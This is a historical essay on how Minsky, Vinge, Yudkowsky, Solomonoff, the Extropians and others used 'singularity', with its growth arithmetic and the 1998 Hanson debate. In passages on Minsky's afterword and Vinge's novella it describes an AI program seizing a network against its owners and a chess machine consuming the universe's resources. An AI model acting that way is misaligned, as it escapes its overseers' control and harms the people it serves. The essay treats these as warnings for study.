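Minsky's second reason, after longevity, is that he thinks human intelligence has reached a plateau. He asks whether Einstein was really a better scientist than Archimedes. To show how little a person can learn, he cites Thomas Landauer's review of memory experiments. Landauer, of Bell Communications Research, found that people who read text, looked at pictures or listened to music never retained more than about 2 bits per second for any length of time. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) At that rate, a person who learned for twelve hours a day for a hundred years would retain about 3.2 billion bits, which would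 fit on a compact disc. Memorizing the works of Shakespeare, at 130 million bits, would take four years.

The brain has about a hundred trillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, or about 30,000 for each of those bits. Minsky concludes that this is plenty of room for a lifetime's memories, and that nanotechnology could someday pack the same storage into something the size of a pea. The result is limited because Landauer measured only what people could report back in a test, and Minsky admits that nobody has a well-founded estimate for skills like painting or skiing. Storing what a person knows is also much easier than building something that can use it.

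The article relies on Minsky's theory of mind from his book *The Society of Mind*. A typical program of the time represented its problem in only one way and broke down when that way failed, whereas a person who gets stuck looks at the problem differently and tries again. Minsky suggests that this is because the brain runs several representations at once, supervised by higher-level processes that detect when one is failing. He argues that once researchers know how these societies of processes work, they can put them into computers. In his view, philosophers who say that a machine would still lack consciousness or a soul are assuming what they set out to prove.

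This is the weakest step in the argument because it depends on a discovery that nobody had made. Minsky admits that every machine built by then lacked "dozens or hundreds" of the ingredients of human thought, and he does not estimate how long it would take to find them.

### Copying machines and fast minds

The article's arithmetic is about how fast a machine copy of a brain could be built. Minsky says engineers would not need to copy every detail, only enough of what each part does to have the same effect on the other parts. He imagines a machine with a trillion components, and a million construction machines that each make a thousand parts per second. Together they would make a billion parts per second and finish in about 17 minutes. If each of the brain's hundred trillion synapses needed its own part, the work would take about 28 hours. Either way, the copy could be built quickly if such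 construction machines existed.

Minsky's builders are machines that copy themselves. Suppose a general-purpose assembly machine that works at the scale of atoms takes one week to copy itself, and every copy does the same. There are 2 machines after one week, 4 after two, and 2ⁿ after n weeks. After 30 weeks, or about seven months, there are 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion. Minsky's figure of "less than a year" to reach a billion is therefore cautious. If nothing interfered, a full year would give 2⁵², about 4.5 quadrillion.

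Something would limit this growth. The machines need raw material and energy, and Minsky deals only with energy, by having them build solar collectors. But even without limits, the growth would be ordinary exponential growth, which has no singularity in the mathematical sense.

Minsky writes that events in computer chips already happen millions of times faster than events in brain cells, and infers from this that people could design minds that think a million times faster than their own. Vinge had used the same figure for the prisoner in the locked house. At that speed, a mind would have a year to think in every 32 seconds. An hour would give it a million hours, or 114 years, which is why Minsky compares each hour to a human lifetime.

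The "hence" assumes that fast components make a fast mind, which is true only if the mind needs no more sequential steps than a brain does. A brain has trillions of synapses working at the same time, and a computer that had to imitate them a few at a time could lose all its speed advantage. Vinge had imagined a similar case in *True Names*, a novella he wrote in 1979 and 1980. Its villain, the Mailman, is a program that corresponds with people by teleprinter and always takes a long time to answer. It needs hours of processing for a few seconds of awareness, and in several years it has been conscious for less than a day. Its enemies think the delays occur because its operator is far away in space. Minsky knew the story well, because he wrote the afterword.

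Minsky's two calculations each describe a single large gain rather than recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own design, or its successor's, so that each round makes the next more effective. The billionth assembler is no better at making assemblers than the first. A mind a million times faster than a person's reaches the same conclusions sooner, and the process stops there unless somebody sets it to work on designing minds. Both gains could still make a runaway possible.

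We can use Minsky's own numbers to show what the missing step would add. Suppose the first fast mind needs ten years of its own time to design a mind twice as fast. That is 316 seconds by an ordinary clock, or a little over five minutes. If each new mind does the same work in half the time the previous one took, the whole infinite series is over in ten and a half minutes. This is the same squared growth as in von Foerster's population formula, and here it would be an intelligence explosion.

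But building each mind also takes time. Minsky's construction machines need 17 minutes to assemble a trillion parts, so however fast the design work became, a new generation could not arrive more often than every 17 minutes. The speed of thought would then double at a nearly constant interval and never become infinite. The series converges only if the new minds also make the builders faster. The example is artificial, but it shows why someone can believe in very fast minds and factories without having an opinion about a singularity.

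In one passage Minsky comes close to describing recursive self-improvement. He says that people are now evolving faster than before, by a kind of "unnatural selection" that can follow explicit plans and pass on acquired characteristics. Recursive self-improvement mostly requires a designer who plans the next generation and passes on everything learned from the last one. But the designers in the article are people or partly rebuilt people, and Minsky never asks whether they would get better at designing each time.

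### How close the article is to Vinge

The future Minsky describes would be a technological singularity by Vinge's definition, because technology creates minds greater than human ones. The two men also expected this to happen in some of the same ways. Minsky's electrodes in the corpus callosum are a fair example of what Vinge called intelligence amplification.

Vinge and Minsky disagreed more about what drives the change. Vinge compared it to "the rise of human life on Earth" and gave its precise cause as greater-than-human intelligence. In Minsky's article the main causes are atomic-scale manufacturing and a better understanding of the brain, which people will want to use to gain greater intelligence, health and a long life. Vinge's four routes to such intelligence don't depend on nanotechnology, but Minsky's way of replacing brains and most of his article do.

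Minsky was also vaguer about time than Vinge, who had given a range of years so that others could hold him to it. Minsky expects the new fabrication machines "in the decades to come" and gives no date for the replacement of a brain. The article describes accessories added one after another, rather than a sudden event. In Edge's *The Third Culture*, he similarly says that "bit by bit we'll rebuild ourselves". In the nanotechnology talk, he said that decisions about new homes for minds would come "within a historically very brief time", but that phrase could mean anything from ten years to a century.

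Vinge and Minsky disagree most about whether anyone can see past the change. Vinge chose the word "singularity" because he thought that unaltered humans could not. Minsky grants that the changes are "difficult to envision", but says it is time to consider what the new world will be like. He imagines two people combining their experience in a single mind. He also asks how many new minds people should produce, what those minds should know from the start and who should decide. In asking these questions, he assumes that people can choose their future. His attitude is closer to that of Moravec, who had told Vinge in 1982 that he meant to ride the curve. Minsky also borrows Moravec's phrase "mind children" for the machines to come.

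The phrase also expresses Minsky's view of what will happen to human beings. Vinge wrote that the human era would end and thought extinction was possible. Minsky answers the question in his title with "Yes, but they will be our children". He doesn't think it makes much sense to talk of "us" and "them".

This is partly a difference in temperament, since both men expected that unaltered humans would no longer be the most capable minds on Earth. But Minsky's answer also covers two different cases. A person who replaces one part of the brain at a time might reasonably claim to be the same person at the end, while a machine designed from scratch doesn't continue anyone's life and is a child only in the sense that people made it. Other people would refuse to change at all. Minsky says that most people will be afraid to change, and at least three-quarters of the audiences he informally polled thought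 life was already too long. He doesn't say what would happen to those who refused, the people Vinge had most reason to worry about.

### What Minsky had said before

Minsky, like Vinge, foresaw a runaway. He described one in 1966 in *Scientific American*, which also published his 1994 article. The magazine reprinted the passage half a century later in *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*.

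There Minsky wrote that a program could improve itself substantially if it had at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems and could recognize an improvement when it found one. With a model of its own workings, it could treat self-improvement as another problem to solve. He saw no inherent reason why a machine could not do this, although the programs of 1966 could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once people had devised programs with a real capacity for self-improvement, he wrote, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin".

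This is recursive self-improvement, but it differs from the version Good described the year before. Good started with a machine already better than people at every intellectual task, including designing machines. Minsky's program can start out much less clever than a person, as long as it can model itself and judge the results. His conditions are easier to test than Good's definition because a researcher can check whether a program meets them. But Minsky, like Good, doesn't rule out that the improvements might keep shrinking, and he gives no reason why the process should be rapid.

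Minsky also thought that the presence of "intellectually superior beings" would utterly change human activities and aspirations, whether or not people could keep some control over the machines, "assuming that we would want to". The 1966 passage describes both superintelligence and an intelligence explosion, two later senses of "singularity", before anyone had used the word for either.

His afterword to Vinge's *True Names* is more alarming. Muehlhauser, in *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s*, dates the original to 1983. In the printed text, Minsky credits the Macintosh with bringing icons into the mainstream. The Macintosh went on sale in January 1984, so he probably finished that version in 1984. By then Vinge's column in *Omni* had been out for a year or more, but the afterword does not contain the word "singularity". Most of it is about the human mind. Minsky thought people operate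 their minds much as Vinge's characters operate their computers, through symbols and without understanding the machinery.

Minsky expected that people would stop writing detailed instructions and would instead express their intentions to very large programs, which would write the code. He saw two dangers in this. The first was that people deceive themselves about what they want, because nobody has a single pure set of wishes to put into words. The second was that the more freedom a servant has in choosing the means, the more ways it can misread the goal, as in the story of the Sorcerer's Apprentice.

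Minsky sees "the ultimate risk" in people designing programs that pursue goals and also make themselves more and more powerful through learning and "self-evolution". He expects people to be tempted to do this, partly to gain power and partly to avoid the effort of working out what they want. He writes that it would take "but the slightest accident of careless design" for such programs to put their own goals ahead of ours.

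Minsky's examples are from fiction, and one is Vinge's Mailman. In the novella, a government team wrote the program to protect computer systems and designed it to grow in power inside them. The managers cancelled the project, but somebody apparently left a copy running. The program was taking over the network to protect it from everyone, including its owners, so it was doing what its designers had asked. If a machine stayed as weak as it was on the first day, somebody could find and correct a mistake like this in its goal. Minsky describes the danger of combining a slightly wrong goal with a growing ability to pursue it.

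Minsky was still thinking along these lines a few years before the 1994 article. Muehlhauser quotes Drexler's recollection of a conversation from about 1990, when Minsky was chairing Drexler's doctoral committee. Minsky remarked that an infant learns language as a subgoal of getting a drink of water, and that a machine trying to play perfect chess might similarly adopt the subgoal of converting the resources of the universe into computers. The goal of playing chess is harmless, but more computing power would help at any level of skill, so the machine would have no reason to stop. Drexler wrote this down some 25 years later, and the wording may be his own, but the idea is consistent with the afterword.

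This suggests that Minsky chose what to emphasize in the 1994 article. It omits the self-improving programs of 1966 and reduces the accident of careless design to one mild sentence about taking care with things "that might be able to reproduce themselves". This is partly because the article is mainly about how to live longer and think better, but his readers may be a bigger reason. In the nanotechnology talk he had joked about frightening the sponsors, but when an audience member asked about hackers, he said there were "glorious prospects" and "dreadful prospects". He said people might have to give up their privacy to catch anyone malicious in time. He added that quasars looked to him like galaxies that had exploded because something bad had happened there, and he wondered how many had been science-fair projects that got out of hand.

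## How other writers used the word, 1988 to 1997

Minsky was one of several writers who credited Vinge with the word but used it differently. By 1997 the word had spread from Vinge's work to other people's fiction, an internet mailing list and a popular-science book. All four senses were in use at the same time, sometimes in replies to the same message.

### Change that overwhelms

In April 1989 the magazine *Analog* published Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction". In a passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, one character asks another about "Singularity" and explains it as a time when the rate of technical change will be "so great that the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". The character attributes the idea to "Vernor and Vinge", an error that treats Vinge as two people.

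This passage uses "singularity" in the acceleration sense. It omits minds greater than ours, which Vinge had named as the cause in *Omni* six years earlier. A reader who knew Vinge only through this passage would think he held roughly the view that he later attributed to von Neumann and distinguished from his own.

The plot doesn't quite fit the definition either. According to Leveau-Vallier's (2016) summary in *The Gentle Seduction*, headbands, nanobots (microscopic robots), rejuvenation and immortality come into the main character's life step by step. Each worries her until she tries it. She gets through the whole transformation in small doses, without ever being overwhelmed.

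Stiegler's story is also an early example of the word being linked to nanotechnology and long life. The publisher of his collection, *The Gentle Seduction* (Stiegler 1990), writes in its description that humanity's transformation through nanotechnology has begun.

### The Extropians

Many of the people who took up the word were Extropians, technological optimists whose movement grew up around *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1988. According to *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, they tended to favour life extension, space development and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). The FAQ recommends ten books on the basics of their thought, including Stiegler's collection, Moravec's *Mind Children* and a book on nanotechnology by Drexler, but nothing by Vinge.

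In 1991 an Extropian named Mark Potts, who wrote as Mark Plus, coined "Singularitarian" for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. The definition doesn't specify which concept. The evidence for the date is thin. More (2001) was compiling a list of the movement's new words in December 2001 and had not yet added "singularitarian", which he called one of the "obvious ones". Any entry with the 1991 date was therefore written at least ten years later. The date is plausible, because a copy of the list, *Lexicon of Terms*, credits Potts with coining another term in August 1991, for the economics of immortal existence. In a remark quoted on the Alignment Forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls that Potts "didn't do much with" the word until Yudkowsky asked to take it over.

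By 1994 outsiders were making fun of this kind of talk. In a passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, an anonymous writer in *Science Fiction Eye* that spring described an illness whose victims talk excitedly about "the 'Singularity'", think it pointless to work in "doomed" industries, and find microelectronics boring and genetic engineering obsolete. The joke is about the acceleration sense of the word, as the victims believe whole industries will be out of date before anyone can build a career in them.

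In an answer written around 1998, the FAQ itself defines the singularity differently, as the time when progress is fastest, which is "singular" because it happens once. More people means more brains at work, so each new technology arrives sooner and supports a still larger population, which is the feedback in von Foerster's formula. But the FAQ predicts that physical limits, such as the speed of light, will eventually slow progress, so its rate must peak at some point.

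This use belongs to the acceleration sense, but mathematically it is nearly the opposite of a singularity. Growth on an S-shaped curve is fastest at an ordinary point in the middle, where nothing becomes infinite or undefined. The answer also says that Vinge has "a different definition", a horizon past which people can say nothing useful about the future, and that this horizon should recede as people approach it. It leaves out the greater minds that Vinge thought would create the horizon.

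John Clark, another Extropian, also said the name referred to uniqueness. He wrote that earlier advances improved our tools, but "in the singularity we become our tools", and that nothing else is like that. His meaning is closest to the superintelligence sense, because the people themselves are improved, as in Minsky's remark about rebuilding brains.

In *The Singularity and Nanotechnology*, a message to the list, Lyle Burkhead (1996) quoted Clark to disagree with him. Burkhead accepted that an unprecedented event was imminent, but he objected that "singularity" implies that nobody can understand it and preferred "crystallization". He argued that tools are extensions of ourselves and that people already have tools, such as drugs and libraries, that improve the body and mind, so finer tools would continue what people were already doing.

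He also doubted that nanotechnology would end the economy. He argued that a "genie machine", which could make anything, would have to do all the work of a large industrial country, about a hundred million jobs. Some products would always be harder to make than others, so even molecular factories would have investors and charge for their products. His estimate assumes that the jobs would be as numerous and as hard to fill as they are when people do them, but cheap artificial workers would change that. Still, he makes a good case that precise manufacturing alone doesn't produce a singularity in any of the four senses.

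### Infinity in 36 months

A much more exact version of the idea appeared on the list two months later, on 28 November 1996, when Yudkowsky posted a letter there addressed to someone who had praised nanotechnology in an interview with *Fortune*. List members had talked about inviting this person to join, but nobody had got in touch. The letter doesn't name its recipient, but its author is certain, because Yudkowsky's name is in the heading and the signature.

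In *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) told the recipient that human history would end in less than thirty years, before nanotechnology could become familiar. He starts from the observation that computers double in power every 18 months, then redefines these as *subjective* months, as the researchers experience them. This makes no difference while people do the research, but once computers do it, faster computers finish 18 months of work in less calendar time.

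Start the clock when computers match human researchers and take over. The first doubling takes 18 months. The machines now think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and so on. The total is

18 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 18 × 2 = 36 months,

which is why Yudkowsky says that computing power "goes to infinity" after three years.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Time left until month 36 | Computing power |
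|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18 months | 18 months | 2 times |
| 2nd | 9 months | 9 months | 4 times |
| 3rd | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 8 times |
| 10th | 26 hours | 26 hours | 1,024 times |
| 20th | 90 seconds | 90 seconds | about a million times |

At the end of each doubling, computing power is 36 divided by the number of months left, the same pattern as in the doomsday formula. In this version, the machines move to better hardware only after a full doubling. If they upgraded continuously, computing power would grow at a rate proportional to its square and become infinite after about 26 months.

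Yudkowsky put the singularity at about 2025. He assumed that matching the brain would take 10¹⁷ operations per second and that the computers of 1996 provided 10¹². Closing that gap takes 16.6 doublings, or about 25 years at the usual pace. The final three years bring the date to late 2024. By the end of 2025, computing power had not become infinite.

The infinity depends on several assumptions that the letter does not spell out:

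- Thinking is the only thing that takes time. A fixed month in a factory for each new generation of chips would remove the infinity, just as assembly time did for Minsky's machines.
- Each doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each needs one and a half times as much as the last, the series still ends, after 72 months. If each needs twice as much, every doubling takes 18 months and the machines only keep the old trend going.
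- A computer with twice the power thinks twice as fast, which is the assumption behind Minsky's million-fold minds.
- There is always another doubling to be found, with no physical limit.

Yudkowsky called his arguments for the calculation "totally implausible". He gave reasons for thinking them too optimistic, since growth can hit a limit, as it does when bacteria in a dish run out of food, and also too pessimistic, since a mind, unlike bacteria, might think of a way around the limit.

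The letter uses the word in the explosion sense, and in its most literal form, a finite-time singularity. But the machines in its numbered argument become faster without becoming any wiser, so what runs away is what Vinge had called weak superhumanity. Two days later Yudkowsky proposed a pamphlet for newcomers, and its outline added "recursive intelligence amplification", in which minds also improve their own intelligence. He wanted the idea to reach most of humanity as soon as possible.

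The letter recommends Yudkowsky's web essay "Staring into the Singularity", which develops the same argument. A later version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), opens with the question of what happens to a two-year doubling time when "computer-based AIs are doing the research". With two years instead of 18 months, the series adds up to 48 months. The pamphlet outline also uses two years but keeps 2025 in its title, "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough". By the letter's figures, a two-year doubling would have moved the date to about 2034.

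### Solomonoff's precedent

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, had found a similar infinity eleven years earlier. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) described a series of milestones, including a machine that could usefully work on improving itself and another with roughly human ability at science and mathematics. He then asked what would happen if people kept buying copies of the second machine and put them to work on computer science.

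Let c be the size of the computer-science community, human and artificial, with the human part counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

The first equation gives the rate at which money adds researchers. The second makes the growth rate of computing power per dollar proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff chose A so that the human community alone would double it every four years. Together the equations give

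dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R,

and the c² makes the community infinite at a finite time for any positive rate of spending. At R = 1, when a year's spending at constant prices would buy a second community as large as the human one, the wait is between four and five years. A tenth of that spending gives about 11 years, and a hundredth between 21 and 22. Cutting the budget delays the infinity surprisingly little, because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

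Solomonoff guessed that by 2025 prices would be low enough to start this process on $10 million a year, which would put the "infinity point" around 2036. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down before that date, and he relied only on growth by a factor of at least 100. That would be enough to produce a century of inventions, from relativity to the digital computer, in a single year.

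Solomonoff's researchers become more numerous, which requires a continuing budget, while Yudkowsky's become faster, and he doesn't mention money. Both assume that computing can go on improving. Solomonoff describes an intelligence explosion issue by issue, as an economist might describe a market, but he doesn't use the word "singularity" or expect the future to be unintelligible. He thinks the machines could explain new technologies to people, who would be foolish to use any they couldn't understand.

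### Objections on the list

Hal Finney, who had followed the list's earlier arguments about the word, replied to Yudkowsky's outline. In *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, Finney (1996) said that some members meant a literally infinite rate of progress and others meant an event horizon past which earlier people could not understand later ones. He thought that Vinge had invented the term in *Marooned in Realtime*, although Vinge had used it three years earlier. He also thought that Vinge's meaning was "runaway intelligence amplification". His message therefore contains the explosion sense and the prediction-horizon sense, along with a mathematical infinity that could belong to either acceleration or explosion.

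Finney's best objection to the doubling argument is that engineers already used faster computers to design the next ones. The 18-month figure already reflects this feedback, so it doesn't measure how much *human* thought a doubling takes. If better tools had been making up for harder problems, each doubling would need more thought than the last, and the intervals would shrink more slowly or not at all.

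He also pointed out that if everyone thinks ten times as fast, progress is ten times faster by the clock but no faster for the people living through it. In Yudkowsky's series, the machines would therefore experience one 18-month project after another, without end, and only an observer who stayed at human speed would see the infinity at month 36.

In *Re: Extropian Form Letter* (1996), Damien Sullivan, posting as Twirlip of Greymist, suggested treating the singularity as a "poetic term", no more rigorous than "sunrise". He asked whether someone raised after the singularity would also find it incomprehensible. A child from a few thousand years ago, brought up today, would presumably be like any other child. This is a fair objection if the future is incomprehensible only because its technology is unfamiliar. It doesn't work against Vinge's version, in which the obstacle is superhuman intelligence,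 because upbringing wouldn't overcome that obstacle any more than it would enable a dog to follow a human argument.

The confusion continued into October 1997, when a member admitted to being puzzled by how others used the word. Dan Clemmensen's reply, *Re: Singularity* (1997), defined it as a point beyond which prediction is impossible "because of the development of superintelligence of some sort". Of the Extropians quoted here, he came closest to Vinge, because he kept both the limit on prediction and its cause. He said that the simplest equations for his own predictions had no mathematical singularity, and that he used the word in deference to Vinge. He preferred to compare the web to very pure water cooled below its freezing point, which stays liquid until a slight disturbance freezes it all at once. He thought the right piece of software could wake the web in the same way. His essay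 *Paths to the Singularity* lists nanotechnology among several technologies that could each set off the change.

Outside the list, Ken MacLeod used the explosion sense in his novel *The Stone Canal* (1996). In the passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, the speaker wants to contain any artificial intelligence "capable of improving itself" and predicts that people will one day control the singularity as they learned to control fire. Yudkowsky and MacLeod both had self-improving machines in mind, but MacLeod's speaker describes an event that people can learn to control, which hardly fits the sense of a limit on understanding.

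### The Spike

Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, preferred his own name for the idea, "the Spike". Broderick (1996), in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, told the list that he was halfway through a book called *The Spike*. He still often used Vinge's term, but thought his own was shorter and easier for people who were not physicists or mathematicians, and he hoped it would catch on.

On the second page of *The Spike* (1997), Broderick says that people expect "an upheaval unprecedented in human history", which others have called a technological singularity, around 2050 or perhaps 2030. The new name fits the acceleration sense, since a steep rise looks like a spike on a graph. It avoids suggesting infinity, but it also loses Vinge's reason for choosing "singularity", because a spike doesn't imply that anything is hidden behind it.

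In *Excerpts from The Spike*, from the revised edition, Broderick (2001) places the edge of the singularity where "the future starts to go completely opaque". This happens after a human-level machine takes charge of its own development. He combines the explosion and prediction-horizon senses, since the machine's runaway development makes the future opaque, but his name for the event, "the Spike", suggests acceleration.

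The same excerpts show how loosely people applied the mathematics. Clemmensen, whom Broderick quotes at length, expected the singularity before May 2006, but thought it illogical to predict the date ten years ahead, because with exponential progress most of the necessary change would come in the last year. With a steady 18-month doubling, only about 37 per cent of the final level is added in the last year. For most of the change to come that late, growth would have to be faster, and he said such growth would begin only at the singularity.

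Broderick counted himself among the enthusiasts who were taking the idea "much farther than Vinge". In a passage from the book, which he later posted to the list in *RE: What is the singularity?*, he reports that Vinge called his own idea "really quite limited". Vinge repeated his prediction of superhuman intelligence and added, "I don't necessarily see any vertical asymptotes", meaning places where a curve rises to infinity.

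## The 1998 debate about what Vinge's singularity was

Vinge had told Broderick that his own idea was "really quite limited", and in 1998 Robin Hanson asked for comments on that idea alone. Hanson was then a health-policy scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, and approached the subject as an economist. He made the request because, he says in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, people had held thousands of conversations about the singularity but rarely kept to one topic long enough to examine it.

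Hanson's list of 34 invitees included himself. Thirteen people wrote comments. Many were regulars of the Extropian movement, such as More and Yudkowsky, but the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen also took part. Hanson had also invited Minsky, Good, Moravec, Drexler and Stent, but none of them commented, so the debate doesn't show what Minsky thought Vinge meant by "singularity".

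Vinge replied to all the comments, and an open discussion ran on the Extropians' mailing list from 6 to 20 September. Hanson's website preserves 15 posts from it, written by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998).

### Bostrom's and Sandberg's lists

Bostrom began by pointing out that different authors meant different things by "the singularity", and that the same author sometimes meant different things on different occasions. He separated three of them:

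- *Verticality*: a time when technology develops extremely fast.
- *Superintelligence*: the creation of artificial intelligence greater than human intelligence.
- *Unpredictability*: a time beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

These correspond roughly to the acceleration, superintelligence and prediction-horizon senses. Bostrom thought Vinge believed all three claims but had not said which of them belonged to the definition. This left open whether, if very fast progress and superintelligence both arrived and people could still predict what came next, there would have been no singularity or one that Vinge had described wrongly. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but he wanted an answer so that people would not talk past one another.

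Vinge reduced his idea to two statements. The first was that the creation of superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years. The second was that such intelligence, if it exists, will produce forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He told Bostrom that verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence.

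This settles part of Bostrom's question, because a slow transition could still be a singularity. The rest is less clear. "Less understandable" is much weaker than "completely unknowable," which Vinge said in his 1995 interview, and people could still predict a good deal about a world that was only less understandable. But Vinge kept "less understandable" as one of his two points, so he still didn't say whether a superhuman world that people could follow easily would count as a singularity.

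Bostrom also considered molecular nanotechnology without superintelligence. He expected very fast progress by the standards of 1998 but no singularity, because designing complex machines or medical instruments would still be enormously difficult. Vinge agreed and thought the design problems would become so complex that progress would level off, as in Stent's golden age.

Broderick's comment also relayed a list by the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg. In a *Transcension*, people become something completely different and unknowable by augmenting themselves or uploading their minds to computers. The *Inflexion Point* is the place on an S-shaped curve where progress stops speeding up and begins to slow. The *Prediction Horizon*, or Wall, is the date after which people can't predict or understand much of what happens.

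Vinge said the Wall was "part of what I wanted to convey". The Inflexion Point is essentially the definition in the Extropians' FAQ. Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous of the three ideas because people used it to end discussion, much as a believer might appeal to the will of God. He also thought it was dangerous because it made the future seem inevitable and left people feeling helpless.

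Neither list has a separate entry for an intelligence explosion, although Yudkowsky, in the same set of comments, defined the singularity as runaway positive feedback. He expected smarter minds to build still smarter ones in a process that might take a fraction of a second.

Several people also objected to the mathematics that the word implied. Benford wrote that a "resistive term", by which he meant ordinary glitches and failures of power and support, can remove any singularity. For example, a quantity that grows as dx/dt = x² becomes infinite on a definite date, but one that grows as dx/dt = x² − 0.01x³ levels off at 100. Peter McCluskey, another commenter, thought the word encouraged apocalyptic expectations and suggested "the transcendence" instead. Vinge conceded that the suggestion of infinity was probably the word's greatest weakness, and said he had never meant to imply infinity.

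### Goldfish, butterflies and embryos

Vinge's claim about understanding drew the most criticism. This surprised him, because people had usually doubted that anyone could build a human-equivalent machine.

Hanson criticized the analogy that superhuman minds are to people as people are to goldfish. It assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale and that nobody can understand a mind much higher up. Hanson argued instead that minds divide sharply into those that can handle abstract ideas and those that can't. A goldfish doesn't understand people because it doesn't understand anything abstractly. People have general language and a growing science of minds, so he saw little reason to think that a superhuman mind couldn't be explained to them. One person may be unable to grasp all of it at once, but groups already manage systems that no member fully understands.

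Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured strong unknowability, but he had found Hanson's sort of view increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years. He described a superhuman creature whose conscious part might be no deeper than a person's. A vastly more complicated society of unconscious processes, as in Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, would lie below it, so the creature would resemble a human being with extraordinarily good intuition.

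People might understand such a creature's goals, and even talk to it, without being able to follow how it reached its conclusions. This obstacle is more modest than the one in the 1993 paper. It is also more believable, because people often can't explain their own intuitions either.

On the list, Finney defended partial prediction with another animal, the butterfly. A butterfly doesn't understand people as we do, but its instincts contain a simple model of the world in which a human is a large animal to avoid, and that model works fairly well. Lice and cockroaches do even better, thriving alongside people. Finney concluded that people might predict some simple things about superhuman minds while missing nearly all of their thinking. However, his insects inherited their models from ancestors that had survived contact with large animals, and nobody has any such experience with superhuman minds.

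Bostrom gave a practical reason for rejecting the idea that the world after the singularity is unpredictable. If nobody can know anything about that world, nobody has a reason to prefer one way of reaching it over another. He thought people could know something about it, because they would create the first superintelligences and could influence their values. With advanced technology, a superintelligence could then make the world conform to those values. He concluded that each plausible set of values defines a "track" toward a particular end state, and that events on a track will probably stay on it. He accepted that a superintelligence might want to turn the universe into park benches, but found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one that did.

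He admitted that his argument depends on the creators making no serious mistake about the machine's values. Minsky had warned of that mistake in his afterword to *True Names*. Even without a mistake, Bostrom said, people might know which value would win and still be unable to work out what a world that maximized it would look like.

Nielsen argued that a future is unpredictable only if people must give every possibility the same probability, and they can already exclude some possibilities. Signals probably can't travel faster than light, and no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Physicists didn't work out the rule against copying until 1982, although it follows from facts they had known since the 1920s. People may therefore be able to discover other limits before any superhuman machine exists. Vinge recalled once suggesting that after the singularity people could attain any goal they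 could state and objectively measure. He accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain unattainable.

### Chislenko's horizon

Alexander Chislenko, another Extropian, no longer believed in a single point at which progress would speed up infinitely or break off. He noticed that people tended to base forecasts on whatever was growing fastest at the time. They had extrapolated population until its growth slowed, and then energy use until that slowed too. They then extrapolated expansion into space, but turned to computer power before that expansion had time to slow. He compared such projections to a calculation he had made with his son of how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years.

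He also doubted that hardware alone would produce better minds. If people could model a small insect in 1998 and had a million times the memory and speed forty years later, he wrote, they might simply have a lot of very fast insects. Better minds would require better design methods, which slow human beings would have to invent or an automatic process like evolution would have to find.

Vinge accepted the point about fashions in forecasting but thought computing was a special case because of its plausible connection with superhuman intelligence. The distinction is fair, since nobody expected burning more oil to lead to superhuman intelligence. But the point about insects was an objection to that connection, and he didn't answer it there. He took it more seriously in his reply to More, where he considered what would happen if software never caught up with hardware.

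Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon". A horizon belongs to an observer, can be approached from many directions and always moves away. He thought the future had already become unpredictable for most people.

Others on the list had similar ideas. The year before, a list member had argued in *Re: Black Goo* that if the singularity is the point past which prediction is meaningless, it disappears for anyone who makes one meaningful prediction. This person wanted to call that limit "the horizon" and keep "singularity" for the event itself, with its rapid feedback and explosion of computing power. Michael Lorrey wrote on 16 September 1998 that the singularity would always lie in the future, because people would see further ahead as they became more intelligent. He said some people would already regard internet users as past it.

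On 19 September Vinge agreed that someone who had become greater than human would more properly call the singularity a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" for two reasons. Past horizons were within the reach of flexible human minds, but he expected this change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human being. "Horizon" also suggests that the same person travels toward it and arrives. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child, which could be called enhancement, though he thought that a poor description.

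The embryo example shows why Vinge could concede this without giving up the idea. Lorrey's singularity depends on the observer's position and never arrives, whereas Vinge's would be a definite change in history, even if people who had gone through it might see it differently from those who had not.

### How fast, and why

Hanson's objections to the speed of the change were more quantitative. He thought many people imagined an engineer whose only task is to make itself 1 per cent smarter, over and over, and assumed the task never gets harder. He objected that people make the easiest improvements first.

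Suppose the first improvement takes a week, and each improvement raises the engineer's speed of thought by 1 per cent.

| Each improvement needs | Result |
|---|---|
| the same amount of thought as the last | infinite speed after 101 weeks |
| 1 per cent more thought than the last | steady exponential growth of about 68 per cent a year |
| 2 per cent more thought than the last | nearly linear growth, with speed doubling in about 100 weeks and tripling in about 200 |

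So a very small difference in how quickly the work gets harder determines whether there is an explosion. Hanson offered some evidence that it does get harder. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and the benefit of further schooling eventually declines. Factory workers improve more and more slowly with practice. Average IQ scores had risen for a century, but the rise had not sped up. Computers had made engineers far more capable without accelerating Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, because chips also became harder to design.

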